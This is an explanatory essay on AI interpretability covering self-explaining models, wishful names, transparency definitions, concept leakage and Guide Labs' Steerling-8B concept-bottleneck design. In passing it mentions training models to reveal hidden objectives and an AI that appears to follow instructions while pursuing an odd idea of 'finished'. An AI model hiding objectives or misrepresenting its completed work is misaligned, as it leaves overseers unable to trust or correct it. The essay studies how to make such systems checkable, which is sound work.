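Modern language models don't keep a log with named columns. Some researchers instead train them to describe their hidden states after those states have formed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question, using existing interpretability tools to work out the correct answers:

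- **What does this direction in the hidden states respond to?** If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **What would happen if part of the hidden state changed?** The target model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes.
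- **What would happen without part of the input?** The target model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict the effect of removing the hint.

The explainer was a copy of the target model that received extra training, while the target stayed fixed. This made the answers easier to check, but strictly speaking, the copy was explaining the original model rather than itself.

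The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers about Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba.

| Explainer | Changing the hidden state | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made the predictions much more accurate. About half of the hints changed Qwen's answer, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. The trained copy also did better than a trained model from another family, which suggests that similar internals help.

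The results for describing directions show a similar pattern. A language model judged how closely each description matched an existing one. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own directions, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times larger, scored at most 74.1. Reusing the description of the most similar direction in the training data scored 58.5.

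An explainer doesn't have to be the same model as its target, since two close relatives of the target scored about 77. Li and colleagues think an explainer's performance depends on how similar its hidden states are to the target's. More similar explainers also need less training. With 0.8% of the training examples, the copy of Llama reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

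This work links words to a model's internals in a testable way, because "city names" correctly describes a direction only if the direction responds to city names. But the descriptions are written after the model has formed its concepts in ordinary training. The commenter wants the link to exist while the AI is learning the concept. Describing concepts afterwards can't stop the model from forming ones that nobody can describe.

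Another limitation is that an automated tool wrote the reference descriptions in ordinary English. For a concept with no human counterpart, the tool may produce a familiar but misleading phrase, and the explainer will learn to repeat it. Some of the existing reference descriptions were wrong, and Li and colleagues found that their explainer's descriptions sometimes predicted a direction's activity slightly better. They recommend always checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

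MIT CSAIL's agenda suggests also training models to behave in line with their explanations. This would encourage a model to use mechanisms that people can describe, so readability would influence which concepts it forms. That is much closer to premise 2. But training a model to explain itself also changes it, so a correct explanation may become wrong during training and researchers would have to keep producing new ones. A model can also often guess the right explanation without consulting its internals. For example, anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

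The same agenda lists related work on training models to describe how further training has changed their weights, or to report their shortcomings and hidden objectives. These methods may help check a model, but they too start with a capable opaque system and try to make it describe itself.

### Wishful names

SHRDLU's goals and the toy program's log are readable largely because people gave their parts sensible names. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called such names "wishful mnemonics" and warned that they can mislead the people who choose them.

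A researcher might name the main part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assume that it understands. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026) describes McDermott's alternative, which is to use a name like G0034. The researcher then has to show what G0034 does, because the name doesn't suggest it.

SHRDLU's symbol for grasping passes this test. If Winograd had called it G0034, someone watching the screen could still have noticed that the simulated hand took hold of a block whenever G0034 succeeded. Its symbol for owning does much worse. A user told SHRDLU that they owned the blue pyramid and every block that wasn't red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU correctly answered that they didn't own the box, which had a pyramid inside. But its answers would have been equally correct if "own" had meant "like", because nothing it did with the symbol had anything to do with property.

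Harnad similarly points out that a program can seem to understand a scene until it makes an absurd mistake, such as treating a telephone as if it disappears when someone hangs up. Until then, programmers can easily overlook that they are supplying the meaning themselves.

In the toy program, a reader could still tell what OUTPUT does if it were renamed, because its effect appears on the screen. The name "hard to say" is more wishful, and "slow to type" would be more accurate. A designer who relied on the original name might expect the program to struggle with long words.

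McDermott's warning is a serious objection to reading concepts by their names, but it is less damaging to the proposal itself, because the designer can also trace each concept to the process behind it. To test this, a developer could replace every name with a code and ask someone else to recover the meanings by watching the system and changing its parts. A concept whose meaning nobody could recover this way would not count as readable, however clear its original name was.

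### Concepts about the world and other people

A system's internals alone can't determine what a concept about the outside world refers to. Imagine two identical programs with cameras, one in a greengrocer's and one in a shop that sells wax fruit. A lemon in front of the first camera produces the same internal state as a wax lemon in front of the second. A designer who inspected only the programs would find no difference, even though one has been detecting lemons and the other wax lemons.

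The obvious reply is to connect concepts about the world to the world through sensors, and to use internals only for concepts about the system. This fits Yudkowsky's graded prediction fairly well, since internals would help with reflective concepts, where he expects the least agreement. But it abandons the commenter's condition that the AI learn concepts *only* from its internals. Harnad also warns that connecting symbols to the world correctly is nearly as hard as explaining cognition as a whole.

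Some reflective concepts pose a more awkward problem because they depend on somebody else's internals. Whether a plan is easy for Maria to understand depends on Maria, and an AI's log records only how much work the plan took the AI. The AI would have to learn about Maria by observing her, as it learns about lemons, and human values raise the same difficulty.

Grounding in internals therefore seems best suited to an AI's concepts about itself, such as what it counts as finishing a task. A designer would benefit from reading those, since an AI with an odd idea of "finished" could cause trouble while appearing to follow instructions. But the designer would still need another way to check what the AI means by a good outcome for people.

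### Long definitions and capable learners

The toy program's concepts are only one or two steps away from its log. The program could then define "a difficult reply" as one with more than three words that are hard to say, and "a question worth avoiding" as one that would need a difficult reply. The designer can still follow these definitions, and can even see that the program will avoid good questions while it is clearing its memory.

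Longer chains are harder to read. If every concept refers to three others, a concept ten levels above the log expands into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, references to log entries. Many would be repeats, and nobody would normally read them all. Programmers manage large programs by trusting the names of intermediate parts, but a reader who does this can be misled by any name that describes what someone hoped a part would do rather than what it does.

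The strongest objection to premise 2 is that nobody has yet shown a capable learner that works under this restriction. The older systems also avoided perception, one of the hardest things to learn. SHRDLU received a perfect description of its simulated blocks, and AERA's prototype got its input from motion trackers and a commercial speech recogniser. Harnad would leave perception to a neural network. None of this work explains how a system could learn to recognise a cat using only parts whose roles its designer already knew.

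Meanwhile, opaque models have become capable without the restriction. GPT-5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, scored 38 out of 41 when Affine Layer ran the SHRDLU conversation on it.

This isn't evidence that the restriction makes capability impossible. AERA learned a simple conversation from a few minutes of observation, and far less effort has gone into systems like it than into language models. A designer could compromise by letting an ordinary network handle perception and language, and requiring explicit definitions only for the AI's concepts about itself. The network could still form its own hidden version of those concepts, so the designer would have to show that the AI's behaviour depends on the definitions they can read.

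## What it takes for a designer to understand a transparent system

An engineer with a neural network's files can look at every number in it, but looking at them doesn't reveal the network's concepts. Premise 3 says that concepts grounded in observable internals stay readable to the designer, so "readable" has to mean more than accessible. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the premise is much easier to defend under some than others.

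### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He described three ways in which a model can be transparent:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. In the strictest version, they can think about the entire model at once.
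- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the learning procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

Researchers still use this list. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so a person can simulate them. But even systems considered easy to read can fail one or more of the tests.

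A *linear model* multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If a model has 10,000 inputs and a person takes ten seconds to multiply and add each one, reproducing one prediction by hand would take about 28 hours. The procedure for learning the weights is well understood. A weight is easy to explain when its input is a simple measurement such as blood pressure, but not when its input is a formula that combines forty measurements.

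Even a weight on a simple input can mislead. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs such as old age. Suppose that 2,000 people had the following rates of flu:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
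| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

If vaccination is the only input, the model learns a weight that raises the predicted risk by 2.6 percentage points. If age is added as a second input, the weight for vaccination lowers the predicted risk by 5.5 points. Each weight accurately describes its model's calculation, but only someone who knows which inputs are missing can say what either means.

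A *decision tree* sorts a case using a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree with 20 levels contains more than a million questions, but it uses only 20 of them for any one prediction. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. A bank could easily check why such a tree rejected one applicant, but nobody could hold in their head how it treats applicants in general. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that simple rules stop being simulatable when there are too many of them.

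Small trees can be unreadable too. *Interpretability in ML* describes a three-level tree that classifies images by the brightness of individual pixels. Anyone could follow it in seconds, but it isn't clear why training selected those pixels. The tree was right half the time, much better than a tree of the same size that used more meaningful features, such as the number of corners. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats every simulatable model as decomposable. The pixel tree seems to be a counterexample, unless a model needs meaningful inputs to count as simulatable.

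The third system is a million-line program that a stranger wrote. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take about 2,800 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Its parts have names, but McDermott's warning about wishful names applies to them. It has a human author instead of a learning procedure, and Lipton notes that humans aren't transparent in any of his three senses. Even so, programmers repair programs like this all the time, and they can do it without understanding the whole program. They find the part that seems relevant to a fault, change it, and run the program to see what happens.

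Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they are using.

The June 2024 proposal depends mainly on decomposability, because nobody could simulate a capable AI by hand, and understanding how an AI learns doesn't reveal what it has learned. But Lipton's version of decomposability requires every part to have an *intuitive* explanation, and a concept that people find intuitive is hardly an unnatural abstraction. With that requirement, premise 3 fails for the concepts it was meant to cover. The premise needs a weaker requirement, that the designer can learn and check an explanation even if it never becomes intuitive.

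The requirements can also be too weak. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines algorithmic transparency as having a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, this definition would include any neural network whose weights are public.

### Readable to whom?

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish transparency from interpretability, which people often confuse. They define transparency as how much information a system provides about its internal workings and training data, and interpretability as how much usable knowledge a particular person gains from that information and from any explanations the system gives. The same system can therefore be interpretable to one person and not to another.

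They illustrate this with a system that assesses loan applications. Its creators want to understand it to improve it. The lender's staff want to make good decisions with it. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, or what grounds there are for challenging a refusal. People whose old loan records were used as training data may want to know what would change if the lender deleted them. A regulator may need to investigate the whole arrangement.

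These interests can conflict. A lender may not want applicants to understand the system too well, because they could manipulate it. Lipton gives the example of people who improve their credit rating by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

Practitioners report similar differences. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found that people's needs depend on whether they build a model, look for its faults or use its results. However, a person's role doesn't determine how much detail they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) points out that an auditor may want to inspect a model as closely as its creators do, without having their expertise. This matters for AI safety because if only the designer can read a system, everyone else has to trust the designer's account of it.

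*How the Machine Thinks* distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) similarly separates proprietary models from models too complicated for anyone to understand. The proposal considers only the designer, who has access and technical knowledge, so only the opacity caused by the nature and scale of machine learning remains.

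The designer also has three advantages over an outsider. The first is the specification, which lists the parts that people designed. In the toy program that learned "hard to say", those parts were nearly everything that mattered. For a neural network, the specification covers the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure but not what the network learned. The second is the training data, in which the designer can look up the texts on which a concept is active. The third and most useful is the ability to change a part and observe the result, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies from the addition network. Someone who can only send questions to a finished product cannot do this.

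But designers have limited time and memory. Developers now train language models on more than a trillion tokens, and a person reading five tokens a second without stopping would need over 6,000 years to read a trillion. Computers can do the searching, but somebody still has to make sense of what they find.

The designer may also lack the concept itself, and privileged access doesn't help much with that. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as successful communication between a machine and a specific person. For example, a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would be gibberish to a patient.

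Marconato and colleagues imagine that the person has knobs that each control something they already have a word for, such as an object's colour or size. The person turns a knob and watches the machine's variables. If a variable responds only to the size knob, and tends to move in one direction as size increases, the person can safely call it "size". If it responds to both size and colour, neither name fits.

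This explains well how people can recognise familiar concepts in a machine, but the designer has no knob to turn for a concept that no person has. The designer might see a variable respond to several knobs and be unable to tell whether it represents a mixture of familiar concepts or a single unfamiliar one.

### Five conditions

The most detailed definition of readability for language models comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds models to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., August 2026) sets out five conditions. It treats a concept as a pair made up of a *model variable* and a *semantic card*. The model variable is something inside the model that affects its output and that people can modify. The semantic card describes the concept for human readers with a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words.

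A model is inherently interpretable, by their definition, if its training procedure produces models that meet these conditions:

1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation correctly predicts how the output will change if someone changes a variable or part of the input.
3. *Validity*: training has prepared the model for the kinds of change used to test the explanation.
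4. *Interpretation*: each card accurately describes what its variable encodes.
5. *Coverage*: the variables in the explanation account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports how much is left over.

Nativeness rules out the common mistake of assuming that a model uses any information found in its hidden states. Researchers can train a separate program to detect a property, such as a sentence's grammar, from those states, and the program may be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses that information.

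Validity matters because a test can disturb the model. A researcher might replace a word with a blank to find out how much the word contributed to an answer. If the training data contained no blanks, the answer may change because the blank is unfamiliar, not because the word is missing. When a test changes a concept's value, Madsen and colleagues require the new value to fall within the range already observed.

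Agreement has a formula:

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

Here y is a possible next token and ℓ_y is the score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. Δℓ_y is the change in that score when someone modifies the model or its input and runs the model again. Δ̂ℓ_y is the change predicted from the explanation alone. The predicted and actual changes must differ by no more than the tolerance, ξ.

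Suppose a model gives the word "goal" a score of 5.0. An explanation attributes 3.2 of this to the concept "sports", 1.1 to "news report" and 0.7 to unidentified sources. The explanation therefore predicts that removing "sports" will lower the score by 3.2. If the score actually falls by 3.0, the error is 0.2, which is within a tolerance of 0.25 but not 0.1. The two named concepts account for 4.3 of the 5.0 points, or 86%.

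If a model adds up its concepts' contributions to get its score, as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B does, a designer can predict exactly how removing a concept will change the score, so the tolerance can be zero.

Madsen and colleagues call the first three conditions *causal faithfulness* because they concern whether the explanation correctly describes what a variable does. Interpretation and coverage make up *semantic faithfulness*. Interpretation concerns whether the human description correctly states what the variable represents, and coverage concerns whether the described variables account for enough of the output to be useful.

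The definition has the precision Lipton asked for, but whoever applies it chooses how strict to make the tolerance and the required coverage. A claim that a model meets all five conditions therefore means little without those numbers. Madsen and colleagues also say they are not claiming to make the whole model understandable. Their conditions apply to particular kinds of question, such as which concepts contributed to a word. A model could meet all five even if nobody understood how it detected which concepts were present.

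### When a label leaves something out

*Concept leakage* occurs when a labelled concept carries information that its label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

For example, the variable might usually be 1.0 for reports on men's matches and 0.7 for reports on women's. Later parts of the model could use this difference to choose between "he" and "she". The variable contributes to the choice, and the explanation correctly predicts what will happen if the designer changes it. All three conditions for causal faithfulness can hold. But the designer sees only that "sports" favoured the word "he", and has no reason to suspect that the variable also encodes gender. The card is incomplete, so the interpretation condition fails.

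Leakage can occur even when people have labelled every training example. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns the shape and size of a white figure on a black background, using complete labels for both. The figure stays in the centre of the image throughout training. Researchers then move it around and test whether a program given only the two learned concepts can predict if the figure is closer to the top right corner or the bottom left. Shape and size are unrelated to the answer, so the program should do no better than chance. In practice, it can do better, so the concepts must also contain some information about position.

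Leakage is measured by how much the supposedly irrelevant concepts improve a program's predictions. If the two corners are equally likely, a program with no other information should give each a probability of 50%, for an average score of −1 on a logarithmic scale measured in bits. If a program using the leaky concepts gives one corner a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time, its average score is about −0.47. The leakage is the difference, 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

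One cause seems to be that models often store a yes-or-no concept as a number with many possible values. Marconato and colleagues discuss an earlier example in which a model must tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". Both animals normally have both, so the concepts shouldn't help. But the model could learn to store "has fur" as 0.93 for cats and 0.97 for dogs, and anyone who rounded both values to "yes" would miss the difference.

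This kind of test works only if the researcher already suspects what is leaking. Someone can test whether a "sports" variable leaks gender because people have the concept of gender and can label examples of it. If the variable leaks something people have no concept of, nobody can label examples of it, and the variable could pass every test anyone thinks to run.

### An unnatural abstraction under the five conditions

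Suppose that a model has a variable with no card. The variable is part of the calculation, so it meets the nativeness condition. The designer correctly calculates that removing it will lower the score of the word "delay" by 1.4, and the change stays within the range that occurred in training. The variable has therefore passed every test of causal faithfulness.

The designer then looks at texts in which the variable is active and finds a bread recipe, a treaty clause and a code comment. Every description they try fails on the next batch. An unnatural abstraction can therefore be fully measurable and still fail the interpretation condition.

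The designer could then invent a plausible-sounding label, which would make the explanation look complete when it is wrong. They could instead count the variable as unexplained. That is more honest, but if there are many such variables, the model will no longer meet the coverage condition.

The commenter in the 2024 discussion wanted both to read strange concepts and to add controls, and causal faithfulness still makes some controls possible when the designer can't read the concept. The designer could switch the variable off, limit its size, or have the system raise an alarm when it becomes unusually active. But knowing how a variable affects the current text doesn't tell the designer when it will be active in the future. A control that seems harmless in testing could remove something important in a case nobody tried.

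A system that fails the interpretation condition may later meet it, because the condition depends on people as well as on the model. A mathematician could write an accurate card for "position on the circle at frequency 14", although the addition network's builders didn't have one when they trained it. But if a concept's only accurate description is thousands of pages long, even a correct card could be useless.

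Guide Labs mostly tries to prevent the problem. Madsen and colleagues prepare their cards before training and use them to label the training text, to steer the model towards ideas that people already have. They define a concept as something an expert can recognise in a text. This is a sensible way to build a useful product, but it is almost the reverse of the 2024 proposal, which lets the AI form strange concepts and relies on the designer to read them afterwards.

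### A rival definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a definition that makes the reader part of the test. A model is interpretable to a person if the two reach the same conclusion from the same information. Write m for the model's calculation, h for the person's reasoning, and τ for the translation from the model's terms into the person's. Then for every input x,

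τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

The left side is the translation of the answer the model calculates, and the right side is the answer the person works out from the translated input.

For example, suppose a model is given pictures of the digits 0 and 1. It represents one picture as (0, 0), which translates to "not a one, not red", and outputs 1, which translates to "even". A person told that the digit isn't a one would conclude that it is a zero, and therefore even, which matches the model's output. If the person's conclusions match the model's outputs for some inputs but not others, the model is partly interpretable to that person.

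Barbiero and colleagues infer that any function is interpretable in principle, because somebody could eventually find a suitable translation and way of reasoning, much as scientists do with nature. Of all these definitions, theirs gives premise 3 the strongest support. But they set no limit on how long the work would take, and they accept that not every user will find every interpretable function easy to understand.

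Checking the definition directly is also impractical. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, and agreement on the ones in a training set doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking concepts instead of pixels. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but Steerling-8B's library has more than 33,000 concepts, which would have far too many combinations to check if every conclusion could depend on all of them at once. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend building a model from small steps that each use few concepts. A step that uses three yes-or-no concepts has only eight combinations to check.

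The basic definition compares only a model's results and not how the model gets them, a weakness that the Guide Labs conditions avoid. A person who adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary will agree with the addition network whenever the network is right, so the network would count as interpretable to someone who had never heard of its circles. The nativeness condition excludes this method as an explanation because the network contains no step that subtracts 113. Barbiero and colleagues also have a stricter version of the definition, which requires the concepts used along the way to match as well as the final answers.

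A model's concepts can match the designer's but have the wrong names. In another example, a model uses concepts with Latin labels to decide whether a digit is even. When shown a zero, it switches on "unum" (one), switches off "nulla" (none), and correctly classifies the digit as even. Translating "unum" as zero and "nulla" as one works perfectly, but a reader who trusted the Latin would have the concepts backwards and couldn't discover the mistake from the model's answers. To find it, someone has to compare each concept with the pictures directly.

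### Predicting when a concept applies

A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* suggests a demanding way to make that comparison. The commenter was the first author of a paper that used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4's hidden states into many separate features. He counts a feature as explainable only if people have an understandable procedure that predicts the feature will be active on a token *if and only if* it actually is.

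A feature's label needs to be checked in both directions. Someone who reads fifty texts on which a feature is active and finds a dog in every one might label it "dogs". They have checked that the feature is active only on dogs, at least in that sample, but not that it is active on most other dogs. It may represent something narrower, such as dogs in adverts. He thinks many people greatly overrate how explainable such features are.

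This seems to be the right test for premise 3, because the designer doesn't have to share the concept or have a word for it. The toy program's "hard to say" passes, since anyone can check the log for more than six discarded words or a memory clearing. The circle in the addition network also passes if the designer has a pocket calculator. AlphaZero's concepts have not passed, since even the grandmasters who had studied them found the right move in fewer than half of the new puzzles.

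The test is hardest to pass for a concept that depends on thousands of parts at once. The only accurate way to tell whether such a concept is active may be to run the model and check. The designer then couldn't predict whether it would be active in situations they hadn't thought to try.

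## Language models that predict through named concepts

Developers can avoid some unreadable concepts by choosing the concepts first and then training a model to use them, as in a *concept bottleneck model*. People label each training example with the concepts it contains as well as the correct answer. One part of the model learns to detect the concepts, and another predicts the answer from the detected concepts alone. A model that identifies birds might first estimate whether a photograph shows a hooked beak and webbed feet, and then choose a species. If the second part only adds up weighted concepts, anyone can see how much each one contributed. They can also correct a mistaken "webbed feet" and see whether the answer changes.

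Madsen and colleagues trace the design to 2020 work on classification by Koh and colleagues. No fixed list of concepts covers everything in a picture or a text, so later versions that generate content have an added channel for whatever the list leaves out.

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies this design to language on a much larger scale than earlier such models. It has about 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its developers named 33,732 *known* concepts before training and let the model form up to 101,196 more itself. The known concepts test whether a model can learn a vocabulary that people chose. The self-formed concepts are a better test of premise 3, because nobody selected them to be readable.

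### Where the names came from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a language model's training text, so Madsen and colleagues made one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million *chunks*, short passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open language model, gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, many with nearly the same meaning, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog".

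The developers sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and threw out about 17,000 that Mistral had rated incoherent. Mistral then wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The developers added short lists for tone, demographic references and matters relevant to AI alignment, which brought the total to 33,732.

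A smaller model learned from 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are rather noisy. Mistral rated how well labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The original labels averaged 3.50, but the smaller model's averaged 2.94 on chunks outside its training set. Steerling therefore learned many of its concepts partly from texts only loosely about them.

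A language model can also give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift*:

lift(word, concept) = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "penalty" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "football" but only 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20. Nine people read the word lists without seeing Mistral's names for the concepts and suggested their own. They rated the concept as recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

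Eight people then rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who had written each name. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. The names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name.

This is good evidence that Mistral's names usually suit the word lists. But the lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling, so the study doesn't establish that Steerling's variables match the names.

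### Splitting a hidden state

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling is instead trained to restore hidden words, and it writes by filling in blocks of 64 blanks, starting with the one it is most confident about. Because Steerling was trained on text with blanks, researchers can blank out a word to measure its influence and still meet the validity condition.

The concept layer sits near the end of the network, just before the model scores each possible token. It receives a hidden state, *h*, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and splits it into three parts:

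h = k̂ + û + ε

To compute the first part, k̂, the model estimates how active each known concept is, from 0 to 1. Each concept also has an embedding, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The model multiplies each embedding by its concept's activation and adds up the results. It computes the second part, û, in the same way from the self-formed concepts. The *residual*, ε, is the hidden state minus the other two parts.

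Every token *y* in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, W_y. The token's score is

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where the dot again means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A single concept with activation *a* and embedding *K* contributes a × (K · W_y). In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active self-formed ones count, so a reader has at most 160 contributions to look at for each score.

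Suppose, in an invented example with two numbers in each list, that the model is completing a report on a football match and is choosing between "goal", with the list (1, 0), and "racket", with the list (0, 2). The known concept "sports" has the embedding (4, 1) and an activation of 0.9, so it adds (3.6, 0.9) to the hidden state. A self-formed concept has the embedding (−1, 1) and an activation of 0.5, so it adds (−0.5, 0.5). Together they add (3.1, 1.4). The hidden state is (3.2, 1.4), so the residual is (0.1, 0).

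In a report on a tennis match, everything is the same except that "sports" has an activation of 0.5, so it adds only (2.0, 0.5) and the hidden state is (1.6, 1.0).

| Contribution from | Football: "goal" | Football: "racket" | Tennis: "goal" | Tennis: "racket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sports" | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-formed concept | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
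| Total score | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The model scores "goal" higher than "racket" in the first report and "racket" higher in the second, and each explanation is arithmetically exact. If a designer removes "sports" from the football report and changes nothing else, the score for "goal" falls by exactly 3.6. But the model uses the strength of "sports" to encode which sport the report is about. This is concept leakage, because the label refers only to sport in general. A designer who saw the activation fall from 0.9 to 0.5 would probably conclude that the second report had less to do with sport.

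### The way round the bottleneck

The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Suppose the model had failed to detect any sport in the football report. The residual would then have been (3.7, 0.9), and the scores would still have been 3.2 and 2.8. An exact breakdown therefore doesn't prove that the named concepts matter. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictions depend mostly on the residual, the breakdown is exact but practically useless.

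The original design had no such gap. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a version whose output depends only on the two sets of concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the model with a residual scored about 36% and the one without scored 31%. Guessing would score 25%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because of this difference between the models.

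Training therefore has to make the model rely on its concepts. It does this partly by randomly blanking out some of the residual, and partly by minimising the sum of four losses, which are measures of error:

- **Language-modelling loss.** This is high when the model gives the hidden words a low probability.
- **Concept loss.** This is high when the detected concepts don't match the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model's estimate for a chunk is the probability that the concept appears in at least one of the hidden words. If its activations on three hidden words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the estimate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3), or about 78%.
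- **Reconstruction loss.** The developers subtract what the labelled concepts should contribute from the hidden state. This loss is high when the self-formed concepts fail to match what is left.
- **Independence loss.** This is high when the known and self-formed parts tend to vary together, which suggests that they carry the same information.

The first two losses can conflict. A "sports" activation that also identifies the sport helps the model predict words, so the language-modelling loss encourages leakage. To prevent this, the developers sometimes replaced the model's activations with the labels during training. A label is either 0 or 1, so its value can't also indicate that the sport is tennis.

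The developers replaced Steerling's own activations with labels every time at the start of training and half the time later on. When they reduced the replacement rate to zero early in a smaller model, a measure of how well the concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, but it reached about 3.7 when they kept the rate at half. They still had to phase out the replacement because no labels exist for text the model has yet to write. By the end of the second stage of training, Steerling was using only its own activations, and the language-modelling loss could again encourage leaks.

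### Four measures of readability

Madsen and colleagues track four measures. Two are the concept and independence losses, applied to new text. *Concept contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts instead of the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

For "goal" in the football report, this is 4.1 / 4.2, or 98%. *Known concept alignment* is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a known concept's name matches the tokens that the concept most strongly promotes.

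Steerling had three stages of training: pretraining, a shorter stage with more mathematics and code, and instruction training on example conversations.

| Measure | After pretraining | After second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
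| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Steerling's concept loss of 0.002, a rounded figure, is weak evidence that it detects concepts well, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model found about eight concepts per chunk in a held-out sample. By a rough calculation, a program that used only this average and gave every concept the same probability for every chunk would have a loss of about 0.0023.

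*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release, reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This means that the model scores a case where a concept is present higher than one where it is absent about 96% of the time.

The concept contribution can be close to 100% even if nobody knows what most of the concepts mean, because it includes self-formed concepts. It also counts contributions that cancel each other out. If the known concepts contribute +10, the self-formed ones −10 and the residual +1, the residual accounts for the whole final score, but the concept contribution is still 95%.

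In a more direct and convincing test, Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several standard tests. This doesn't contradict the earlier comparison, in which the smaller model was trained without a residual. Once trained, Steerling seems to depend mostly on its known and self-formed concepts.

An alignment score of 3.77 is decent but not excellent. On Mistral's scale, 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept but include significant off-topic items, and 4 means they mostly represent it. Mistral also wrote the tags and the names, so its systematic errors could affect both the concepts and their scores.

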